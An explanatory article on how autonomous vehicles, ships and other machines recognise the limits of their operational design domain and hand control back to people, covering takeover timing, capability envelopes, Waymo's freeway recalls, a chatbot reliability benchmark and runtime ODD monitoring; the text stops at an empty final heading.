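# Recognising the limits of an autonomous system, and handing control back to a person in complex environments

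## What it means for a machine to reach its limit and hand over

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Driverless taxis, survey drones and self-navigating ferries are all autonomous to some degree. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues distinguish automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, from autonomous ones, which have to make decisions under uncertainty using data about an unstructured world. Most real machines fall between the two.

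Most machines that are autonomous in this sense still have an operator, a person whose job is to supervise the machine or take over from it. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a watch officer on a ship's bridge, a controller in a chemical plant, or someone at a screen many kilometres away.

Every autonomous system performs acceptably only within some range of conditions, called its capability envelope. Fog, a failed sensor or an overturned lorry can take it outside that range. Either the machine must then bring itself to a safe state, or the operator must take control. The whole transfer of control is called a handover, and the person's part in it, from noticing the need to acting effectively, is called the takeover. Researchers have measured handovers mostly in road vehicles, and the most widely used terms for who is supposed to do what also come from driving.

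### Who must notice, and who must respond

That vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The current text is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which SAE International publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines the levels by dividing up the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handover because each gives the person a different job.

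At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver must notice when the system is going wrong and correct it, and the definition of Level 2 does not guarantee a warning. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rules for such systems, notes that a Level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions it cannot handle, and that the better it works, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will watch. The rules therefore require the car to check that the driver is engaged, and to stop if the driver ignores its warnings. The regulation also acknowledges that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

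At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, and monitors its own performance. The person may stop watching the road but must remain "fallback-ready". When the system detects that it can no longer continue, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person responds.

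Under an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), a fallback-ready person has to be receptive but does not have to monitor. Someone can hear a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, for example, without having been monitoring either. If a tie rod in the steering breaks and the car lurches to the left, a receptive person will feel it and should act, whether or not the system asks them to take over. The same person may well miss the glass falling out of the left wing mirror, and the standard does not treat that as a lapse.

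A Level 4 system can detect that it has reached its limit and bring itself to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable stopped state, such as standing on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Its designers may let a person take over, or may rule that out to reduce the risk of a crash. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it in every case within their ODD, as a Level 4 system must.

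The levels describe roles, which people do not always perform. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* notes that a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. A level specifies who should notice a limit but does not guarantee that anyone will. Even the assignment of roles is not always clear to the people who rely on the levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme and found a mismatch between the clarity it provides and what its audience understands. The matter has become more pressing since June 2026, when a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving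 Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed clear guidance for users but still pressed regulators to make the role of "driver" or "fallback user" transparent and consistent across regulations.

### Four ways of reaching a limit

In the easiest case, the machine warns the driver well in advance. A system that drives only in motorway traffic jams must hand over when the jam clears or the exit comes up, and the exit is on the map before the journey begins. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without a supervising driver, requires the takeover request for such "planned events" to come early enough that, if the driver never responds, the car will stop before it reaches the event.

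Other limits arise with little notice. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. In the extreme case, the camera of a simple lane-keeping feature fails, the warning appears just as the feature switches off, and the driver has to steer at once.

Sometimes the operator notices that the system has reached its limit before any alarm sounds. For example, when adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the vehicle ahead, lets the gap shrink in a curve, the driver sees this and brakes. At Level 2, the driver is meant to watch for such problems and step in even without an alarm.

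Sometimes nobody notices in time that the system has reached its limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two such crashes. In early 2024, two Ford cars, each travelling at more than 70 mph under a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. The recorded data showed no braking or steering by the car or the driver before either impact.

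A machine that reaches or passes its limit without warning has failed silently. The shrinking gap in the curve is also a silent failure, and only a driver who happens to be watching keeps it from becoming a crash. But Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation erodes the attention and skill needed for such a rescue.

### The time condition

Noticing is of no use unless it comes early enough. The time budget is the time between the warning and the moment when the machine can no longer cope or a collision would occur. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control action; if there is no request, it runs from the event itself, and so includes however long the person takes to notice. A handover can succeed only if

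time budget ≥ takeover time + time needed for the manoeuvre.

How much warning a driver gets depends on how far ahead the system recognises a problem and how fast the car is travelling. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) recognises a blocked lane 150 metres ahead and warns immediately, the driver has 150 ÷ 30 = 5 seconds before reaching it. To give 10 seconds of warning, the system would have to recognise the blockage at 300 metres.

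The budget assumes that the car travels at full speed, so the manoeuvre term for braking is the time the car would take to cover its stopping distance at that speed. Suppose the driver brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s², the most that United Nations rules normally allow a car to aim for when it brings itself to a stop. The car stops in 112.5 metres, a distance it would cross in 3.75 seconds at full speed. The stop itself takes 7.5 seconds, but this doesn't rule out a 5-second budget because braking uses only 3.75 seconds of it. A swerve into the next lane at constant speed would use its full duration. The takeover times below are assumed for illustration; real ones vary a good deal with the person and the situation.

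| Hazard recognised at | Time budget | Takeover time | Braking, at full-speed equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5 s | 1 s | 3.75 s | Stops with 0.25 s in hand |
| 150 m | 5 s | 3 s | 3.75 s | Short by 1.75 s |
| 300 m | 10 s | 3 s | 3.75 s | Stops with 3.25 s in hand |
| 300 m | 10 s | 8 s | 3.75 s | Short by 1.75 s |

The two failures have different causes. A driver who needs 3 seconds is quick enough when the warning comes at 300 metres but too slow when it comes at 150, so the failure in the second row is due to late detection. In the last row the machine gives its warning at twice that distance, but the person, perhaps absorbed in a film, takes too long to respond. In both cases the driver starts to brake with 60 metres left and reaches the obstacle at about 20 m/s, or roughly 74 km/h. Braking twice as hard would stop the car in 56 metres and just avoid the collision,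 on a dry road with nobody close behind. Hard braking can make up for some lost time, but a system that relies on it has no margin for rain or for a driver who presses the pedal too gently.

A faster car reaches a hazard sooner and needs more time to stop. One of the two Ford crashes happened in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph, and the car was doing about 72. The NTSB concluded that at the limit the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or to make the crash less severe. At 72 mph, a car would reach a hazard 150 metres away in 4.7 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² would use up the distance it covers in 4 of those seconds, leaving the driver well under a second to react. At 45 mph, the hazard is 7.5 seconds away and braking uses up the equivalent of 2.5, which leaves about 5 seconds to react.

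The UN lane-keeping rules effectively write a version of the condition into law. After a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop on its own. At 30 m/s it travels 300 metres in that time and needs another 112.5 metres to stop, so a request for a planned event must come more than 400 metres before it, unless the car slows down while it waits, as the rules permit. The same calculation gives about 525 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the UN now allows for these systems, and about 200 metres at 60 km/h, the original limit.

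A car can easily warn the driver half a kilometre before an exit that is on its map, but that may be impossible for a load that has just fallen off a truck. Because the regulation cannot guarantee the driver a particular amount of time to respond to such sudden hazards, it requires the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself if a collision becomes imminent.

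### Cars, aircraft, ships and control rooms

The inequality holds wherever a machine hands over to a person, but its quantities vary widely between settings. On the road, the time budget is usually only seconds. But a car can nearly always stop, and once stopped it no longer needs anyone to steer it, though it is not always safe.

An aircraft in flight has no such state. A person or the automation must keep flying it until it lands, so the manoeuvre that ends the emergency may last an hour. Height does give the crew time to work out what has gone wrong. They may have minutes at cruising altitude, but only a second or two just above the runway.

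Ships move slowly, and in open water a person can have plenty of time to take over. But a large vessel takes a long time to turn or stop, so the manoeuvre can use up most of that time. The time available also changes during a voyage. Hoem and colleagues describe an arrangement in which computers run the ship in open, quiet water, while a captain or a remote control centre keeps close control in heavy traffic outside the harbour. They expect that operators on land will not watch one vessel continuously and will need time to understand a situation before they act, which lengthens the takeover. Near a quay, operators may not have that time. During trials in Norway, a small-scale version of a self-driving passenger ferry lost the system that holds it in position and ran into the harbour.

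In a refinery or a power station, a fault may develop over minutes or hours, but control-room operators spend much of the takeover time working out which of many interacting parts is at fault before any action makes sense. Shutting the plant down is the nearest equivalent to pulling a car over, and it can also take a long time. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat, and needing cooling, for days after its operators have stopped the chain reaction.

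## The capability envelope and the conditions a system is approved for

The time budget runs out when the machine can no longer handle the conditions, so a timely warning depends on knowing where that point is. Makers and regulators usually define it with a list of permitted conditions, such as types of road, kinds of weather and a maximum speed. The list records someone's decision about where the machine may work, which can differ from where it actually works.

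### The envelope and its neighbours

To define the capability envelope exactly, let c stand for one combination of conditions, including both the surroundings (road, weather, traffic) and the machine's own state (a dirty lens, worn brakes). Let p(c) be the probability that the system performs acceptably in that combination. The envelope is then

E = { c : p(c) ≥ 1 − ε },

where ε is the failure rate that someone has decided to tolerate. A stricter ε gives the same machine a smaller envelope.

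Whether a system passes also depends on how finely one divides the conditions. Suppose that one freeway trip in a thousand meets a closed lane, and that a car gets every closed lane wrong but nothing else. The condition "freeway" then has p = 0.999 and may well pass, even though "freeway with a closed lane" has p = 0. An average over a broad condition can hide this kind of failure, however many trips it includes.

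Unlike the capability envelope, the operational design domain (ODD) depends on what someone has declared or approved. In the SAE and ISO taxonomy, it begins as a statement of design intent, which may restrict location, time of day, weather, traffic and road features. Regulators can turn that statement into a permission. The California Department of Motor Vehicles must approve a permit application before a manufacturer can deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, and it has a separate procedure for amending a permit's operational parameters. An approval can therefore change the ODD overnight without any change to the machine.

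The capability envelope of a machine that has learned from examples overlaps with its training distribution, the range and mix of situations those examples came from, but the two are not the same. A learned model may cope with a kind of lorry that was absent from its training data, and it may fail in a situation that appeared there only a handful of times. Unfamiliarity is a reason for suspicion, which is why engineers build detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, but it does not show whether the machine can do the job.

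David Woods, who studies resilience at Ohio State University, uses the term "competence envelope" for the situations that a whole working system, including its people and procedures as well as its equipment, is prepared to handle. He stresses that the envelope's boundary moves as demands and resources change, and that people inside the system are often mistaken about where the boundary is.

A proposal from shipping lies between the ODD and Woods's idea. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2022), Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl argued that an ODD suits ships poorly because people will still share the work with the automation in ordinary operation. Their "operational envelope" lists the conditions and assigns responsibility in each to the automation or to a human operator, so the operators' capabilities are part of what an authority approves. An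 operator may leave the controls only where the automation can give more notice than that operator's longest response time. If a ferry's shore operator minds one vessel on weekdays and six on Sundays, the ferry's capability envelope is the same all week, but its operational envelope shrinks on Sundays because the operator may take longer to respond.

### Where approval and competence part

Any condition falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is inside the ODD and whether it is inside the capability envelope. When it is inside both, the system is approved for the condition and can handle it. Much of the driving done by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, seems to belong in this group. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that crash rates for Waymo's cars were 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco,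 according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

A machine may also be competent in conditions it is not approved for. Its owner then loses business and its users lose convenience, but this puts no one at risk.

A system creates a hazard when it enters conditions it is neither approved for nor able to handle. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor provides some protection. It compares the surroundings with the approved conditions, and can detect when the system has left them and trigger a stop or a takeover request.

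That protection is missing where a condition is approved but the machine cannot handle it competently. A monitor that checks conditions against the permitted list detects no problem, so the machine fails without sending a takeover request. The supervising operator also has less reason to watch closely, because the maker has said that the system handles such conditions.

How much this matters depends on how often the condition turns up and how badly a failure would end. If f(c) is the frequency of a condition and h(c) the harm when the machine fails in it, the expected harm from approving a domain D is

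Σ f(c) × (1 − p(c)) × h(c), summed over every c in D.

An engineer can reduce the sum by repairing the machine to raise p(c), or a regulator can remove conditions from D. Removing a condition also forbids whatever the machine was doing well in it.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo had driven on California highways for years before it began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In spring 2026, its cars began driving into roadworks.

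Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. One car in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones that the road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation, which for software means an update.

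Waymo gave two causes, which could act separately or together. The system might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. Only the first is a failure to notice a limit. In the second, the car may detect the cones but still drive between them to avoid the other hazard. Waymo's flood recall the same spring is a clearer example of a problem that better sensors would not have fixed. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

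These cars were approved to drive on freeways, and freeways have closures, so a car that cannot be relied on to stay out of closed lanes is not competent at the approved task. One could object that the cars were outside their approved domain, since no permit covers driving in a closed lane. That objection suggests a second repair: besides training the car to handle closures correctly, a developer can enable it to detect when it has entered one and its driving may be unreliable.

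The June remedy did some of each. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone. This help matters because a driverless taxi has nobody on board whose job is to take over. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

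The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, the DMV told reporters (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The next day in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November the DMV called the company's driverless vehicles an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways, citing the similar incidents of 18 May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too.

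Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three days later three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these events. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall and kept its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

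### What the recurrence shows

The June repair did not bring closed freeway lanes inside the envelope. It is unclear whether it helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it. A fleet that drives more will also meet more closures, so the repair may have cut the failure rate considerably and still left eleven failures in six weeks.

Those numbers would also have been hard to establish in advance. Suppose again that one freeway trip in a thousand meets a closure, and that the developer wants 95% confidence that the car mishandles fewer than one closure in fifty. The car would have to handle about 150 closures in a row without a mistake, because 0.98 to the power of 150 is just under 0.05. At one closure per thousand trips, that would take about 150,000 trips. After any update that might affect how the car handles closures, the earlier results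 are weaker evidence, and some of the testing has to be repeated. Simulation and staged tests can supply closures faster, but only the kinds that somebody thinks to include.

The term "closed lane" covers a variety of situations. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on a ramp, in the Bay Area they passed between cones, and in San Francisco the obstacle was a line of moving police cars. Road crews and police officers adapt each closure to the place and the moment, so there is no complete list to work through. A fix for the last few incidents may not work for the next kind of closure.

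Waymo's handling of school buses raises the same doubt. In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars would sometimes stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, and that all affected vehicles had received new software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that software had failed. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

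Shrinking the approved domain is faster than repairing a fault, and it does not require anyone to understand the fault. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps as an interim measure against floods. The freeway ban works the same way, but it also forbids many ordinary journeys on open freeways that the cars can manage. To resume them, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that it has corrected the fault, which again raises the problem of evidence.

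On 14 August, between the two freeway recalls, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. Nothing suggests that this caused the November incidents, but an operator that expands before a repair has been proven will meet more of the conditions that the repair has missed.

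### Best performance and reliable minimum

General AI models such as chatbots seldom come with anything as definite as an ODD. Users infer the envelope from what they have seen the model do, and one impressive success can lead them to overestimate it greatly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how large that overestimate can be. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer with a minute's thought, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in names, order or layout but set the same task. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times.

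A model's six answers to a question can yield very different scores, depending on the measure. The usual score is the share that are right. The ceiling, or best performance, is the chance that at least one of four answers drawn from the six is right. The floor, or reliable minimum, is the chance that all four are right. If c of the six answers are correct, the floor is the number of ways to choose four answers from those c, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose four from six.

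| Correct answers out of six | Usual score | Ceiling: at least one of four right | Floor: all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The measure of most interest, the floor, requires sixteen correct answers in a family, four to each of its four questions. The five best models each had a ceiling of 100%, meaning that they could always get something right in every family. Their floors averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. The weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a ceiling of 98.8% and a floor of 18.6%. Small differences in the usual score became large at the floor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time, though 4.4 of those points came from refusals to answer, which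 count as failures.

These figures overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a handful of earlier models got wrong. The comparison with people is also looser than the benchmark's name suggests. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models managed on a single try, and the researchers didn't test whether the raters could answer correctly sixteen times in a row. The test shows that a model's worst performance can fall far below its best, but it doesn't show that a person's worst performance is better than a model's.

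For anyone trying to map an envelope, the pattern of failures within the families is more troubling than the scores. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the near-identical questions in the same family. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version and little trouble with the rest. The envelope therefore has gaps that success on very similar questions does little to reveal.

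*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) had earlier proposed looking for a model's "reliability frontier", the hardest test on which it scores 100%, using mathematics tests that ranged from single sums to high-school problems. This works if failures begin at some level of difficulty and continue beyond it, but what is difficult for people can be easy for a model. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people found hard tended to be easy for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The human and machine scores come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. An operator who assumes that a machine can do whatever people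 find easy will often misjudge its capability envelope.

The gaps in a driving system's capability envelope may be rarer or larger than those in a chatbot's. Still, Waymo's cars handled an unknown number of lane closures correctly and then drove into others that a human driver would have found obvious.

### Brittle edges and graceful extensibility

How performance declines near the boundary matters for handover as much as where the boundary lies. Some systems get worse gradually as conditions worsen. A car in thickening fog can slow down so that it can still stop within the distance it can see. If it brakes at 4 m/s², and ignoring reaction time, it could travel at 30 m/s with 112.5 metres of visibility, 20 m/s with 50 metres and 10 m/s with 12.5 metres. Passengers and a remote operator would notice the car slowing well before it became unable to continue.

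A brittle system performs well right up to its boundary and then fails abruptly. The cars that drove at speed into construction zones failed this way. They did not slow down beforehand, because their systems had detected no problem. When a system is brittle, the operator sees no sign of trouble until there is little time left to take over.

Woods's answer to brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch its capacity when surprises push it towards its boundary. Unlike gradual degradation, in which a system does less and less, it involves finding more resources. As a hospital emergency department fills up, staff treat patients in corridors, call in colleagues and ask other wards to take the less seriously ill. They have to begin before the last bed is taken, while they still have room to rearrange things.

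"The theory of graceful extensibility" (Woods, 2018) argues that any system's envelope has an edge because its resources are finite. The world around the system keeps changing, so events will eventually cross that edge, however much work has gone into widening the envelope. A system therefore needs a way to sense that it is running short of capacity and to draw on others before it runs out. The argument is strongest for open-ended situations such as lane closures. Waymo updated its software in June and again on 6 November, and after each update its cars encountered closures that they could not handle. Two parts of the June remedy did not rely on foreseeing every closure. Slowing down when the car might be in a construction zone makes the edge less abrupt, and remote assistance lets the car draw on a person's judgement.

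But the theory is hard to test. Unless someone measures graceful extensibility beforehand, one can credit it when a system survives a surprise and blame its absence when a system fails, so the explanation fits every outcome. Case-by-case repair, which the theory's proponents disparage, also has a strong record. Commercial aviation became very safe largely by investigating accidents one at a time and fixing what each one exposed. Spare capacity also costs money, and remote operators who wait for calls that seldom come are an obvious target when a company needs to save.

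Aviation's record is a weaker objection than it looks, because airlines kept trained pilots on board, and they handled many problems that had not yet been fixed. A driverless car has no such person on board, but it can usually stop, which an aircraft cannot do in flight, and stopping is enough for many surprises. The car does need some way to detect that it has met a situation its software cannot interpret. A developer could measure this without settling whether Woods's theory is right, by laying out road closures in ways the software's designers have never seen and counting how many cars slow down or call for help before they reach the cones.

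## Monitoring limits that can be specified in advance

Some limits are easy to write down. For example, a manufacturer that does not want its car to drive in thick fog can set a minimum visibility. A runtime monitor, a component that checks conditions while the machine is working, can then compare the current visibility with that minimum. The comparison is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in measuring the right things and reacting before the machine reaches a limit.

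### From a list of conditions to a working check

Engineers can take the attributes from ISO 34503, an international standard for describing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (rain, fog, wind) and dynamic elements such as other traffic. The standard uses ordinary language, so engineers have to turn each attribute into a range that a computer can check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this with a configuration language from Apple. Its template allows lanes between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide and speed limits up to 30. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31, the software gave an error pointing to the faulty line and did not produce the ODD. This check catches mistakes in the written specification, but checking the road itself requires sensors,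 and the researchers left runtime checks to later work.

Setting a separate range for each attribute can miss how the attributes combine. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tightest turn a car can make, which depends on its speed. The visibility a car needs also depends on its speed.

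The monitor then needs a current value for each attribute. Satellite positioning and a map can supply the road type, but many attributes, such as blurred lane markings or light sleet, have no dedicated sensor, and training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which are general AI models that can answer questions about pictures, could identify these attributes without special training. The researchers collected ten photographs for each of 232 ODD concepts and counted how often a model named each photograph's main concept.

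The results depended heavily on the instructions. Given a plain list of labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 40% of the concepts. It found 73% when the researchers split the task among five prompts, each telling the model to act as a specialist in one area, such as weather or road markings, and to reason through set steps. Asking the model to re-examine its answers to the plain list lowered the score to 36%. With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also found 73%, while Molmo-72B, the weakest of the four models, found 45%.

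The researchers judged 73% too low for a monitor on board a car, but good enough for auditing a route beforehand, when a person can catch the mistakes. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. However, the photographs were mostly clear daytime pictures chosen because they showed the concept unambiguously, while images from a moving camera in the rain are not selected for clarity.

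Because each photograph had only one label, that test could measure misses but not false alarms. A second test, on street scenes with more common and obvious elements, measured both. Gemini found 97.7% of the elements, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. A false alarm can make a car stop or hand over control for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

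### How far away the boundary is

A monitor that only reports whether the car is inside its ODD gives no advance warning. To get one, engineers need a measure of the remaining margin. Let x stand for the current state of the car and its surroundings, and let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the permitted conditions, zero at their boundary and negative outside. The safe set is then

C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }.

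*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) gives the usual definition of safety for such a set, which is that a system that starts inside it must stay inside it. With several attributes, engineers can put the margins on a common scale and use the smallest as h.

If h is falling, the estimated time to the boundary is the margin divided by its rate of decrease:

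T = h ÷ (−dh/dt).

Where the machine controls its own approach to the boundary, engineers can turn this estimate into a rule. A control barrier function is a margin h for which the controller can always find an action that keeps −dh/dt from exceeding some function of h. In the simplest case the limit is αh, where α is a constant, so T can never fall below 1/α. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot may approach a wall at no more than 2 m/s when it is 4 metres away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away, so it slows down as it gets closer and never touches the wall.

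The controller cannot change the fog, so the car can only monitor the shrinking margin. Suppose that its ODD requires at least 150 metres of visibility, and that it is driving into fog at 30 m/s. Its sensors measure 300 metres of visibility, falling by 10 metres every second. The margin is then h = 300 − 150 = 150 metres, and the time left before the car reaches the limit is T = 150 ÷ 10 = 15 seconds. To give the driver 10 seconds of warning, the car must send the takeover request 5 seconds from now, when measured visibility reaches 250 metres.

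Now suppose the visibility reading may be wrong by up to 30 metres in either direction, and the rate by up to 2 m/s. In the worst case, the true visibility is 270 metres and falling at 12 m/s, so T = (270 − 150) ÷ 12 = 10 seconds, and the car has to send the request immediately.

| Visibility reading | Time to boundary if the sensors are exact | Time to boundary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 15 s | 10 s |
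| 270 m | 12 s | 7.5 s |
| 250 m | 10 s | 5.8 s |
| 200 m | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| 180 m | 3 s | 0 s |

The maker approved the car for visibility down to 150 metres, but once the sensor reading drops below 180, the car may already have left its ODD. If the car hands back control at that point and its sensor reads 30 metres too low, the handover will come at a true visibility of 210 metres, even in steady mist.

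The rate is harder to measure than the visibility. A constant error, perhaps from poor calibration, cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from another, but random errors do not. If two readings 5 seconds apart can each be wrong by 30 metres, their difference can be wrong by 60 metres and the rate by 12 m/s, which is more than the true rate. Taking the readings 30 seconds apart cuts the error to 2 m/s, but by then the car in the example would have been outside its ODD for 15 seconds.

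The car can gain time by slowing down, provided the ODD ties the required visibility to speed. Slowing from 30 m/s to 20 m/s shortens its braking distance at 4 m/s² by 62.5 metres. If the required visibility falls by the same amount, the boundary moves that much further away, giving the car about 6 more seconds. The car also enters the fog more slowly.

Control theorists handle sensor error in much the same way as in the worst-case column. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) treats the error as unknown but confined to a known set. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) subtracts an error bound from h, so that whenever the estimated state passes this stricter test, the true state is inside the safe set. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, for controllers that meet a suitable robustness condition, the original guarantee still holds under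 small errors, but under larger ones the system is guaranteed only to stay within a somewhat bigger set.

A bound on the error is useful only if it holds in the conditions that matter, and glare or fog can degrade the sensor meant to measure those conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's supervised driving system, which relies entirely on cameras. Tesla had built a detector for degraded camera performance, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage in March 2026.

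### Exits on the map and exits without notice

Limits marked on a map are among the easiest for a car to predict, easier than steadily thickening fog. If the approved stretch of motorway ends in 3 kilometres, a car travelling at 30 m/s has 100 seconds left, and a positioning error of 50 metres changes that by less than 2 seconds. However, the map may not show roadworks that began that morning.

In the opposite case, the car rounds a bend into dense fog and visibility falls from 300 metres to 80 between one reading and the next. The margin h drops from 150 to −70 without passing through the small values that would have triggered a warning. Because h was not falling just before the bend, the formula for T predicted no exit.

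Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, proposed a monitor with a separate alert for each kind of trouble. It forecasts the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD) several steps ahead, for example ten half-second steps, and calculates the probability that the car will then be outside its ODD. Passing a lower threshold triggers a standard warning, and passing a higher one triggers a critical warning. The monitor can only detect sudden changes after they happen, by comparing each new observation with the forecast and raising an alert if the forecast gave it a very low probability.

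The forecast also depends heavily on the model used. The simplest one the researchers offer treats each attribute as a random walk, in which the best guess for the future is the present value. Suppose visibility is 170 metres and the forecast for 5 seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 15 metres. Under the random walk, the chance of visibility falling below 150 metres is about 9%. If the model also includes a steady fall of 10 metres a second, the expected visibility is 120 metres and, with the same spread, the chance is about 98%. Ríos Insua and colleagues say the forecast horizon should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer, and 5 seconds is only half of what the UN lane-keeping rules normally give a driver to respond.

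An attribute that hovers near its limit may take the system in and out of its ODD repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a system that is outside its ODD whenever the delay on its radio link exceeds 250 milliseconds. Engineers can prevent repeated handovers by using two thresholds, so that a car that disengages at 250 milliseconds resumes only after the delay has stayed below, say, 200 milliseconds for a minute. Undetected crossings are worse, because if a fault occurs while the car is outside its ODD, whether it can still stop safely may depend on luck.

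### From an alarm to a response

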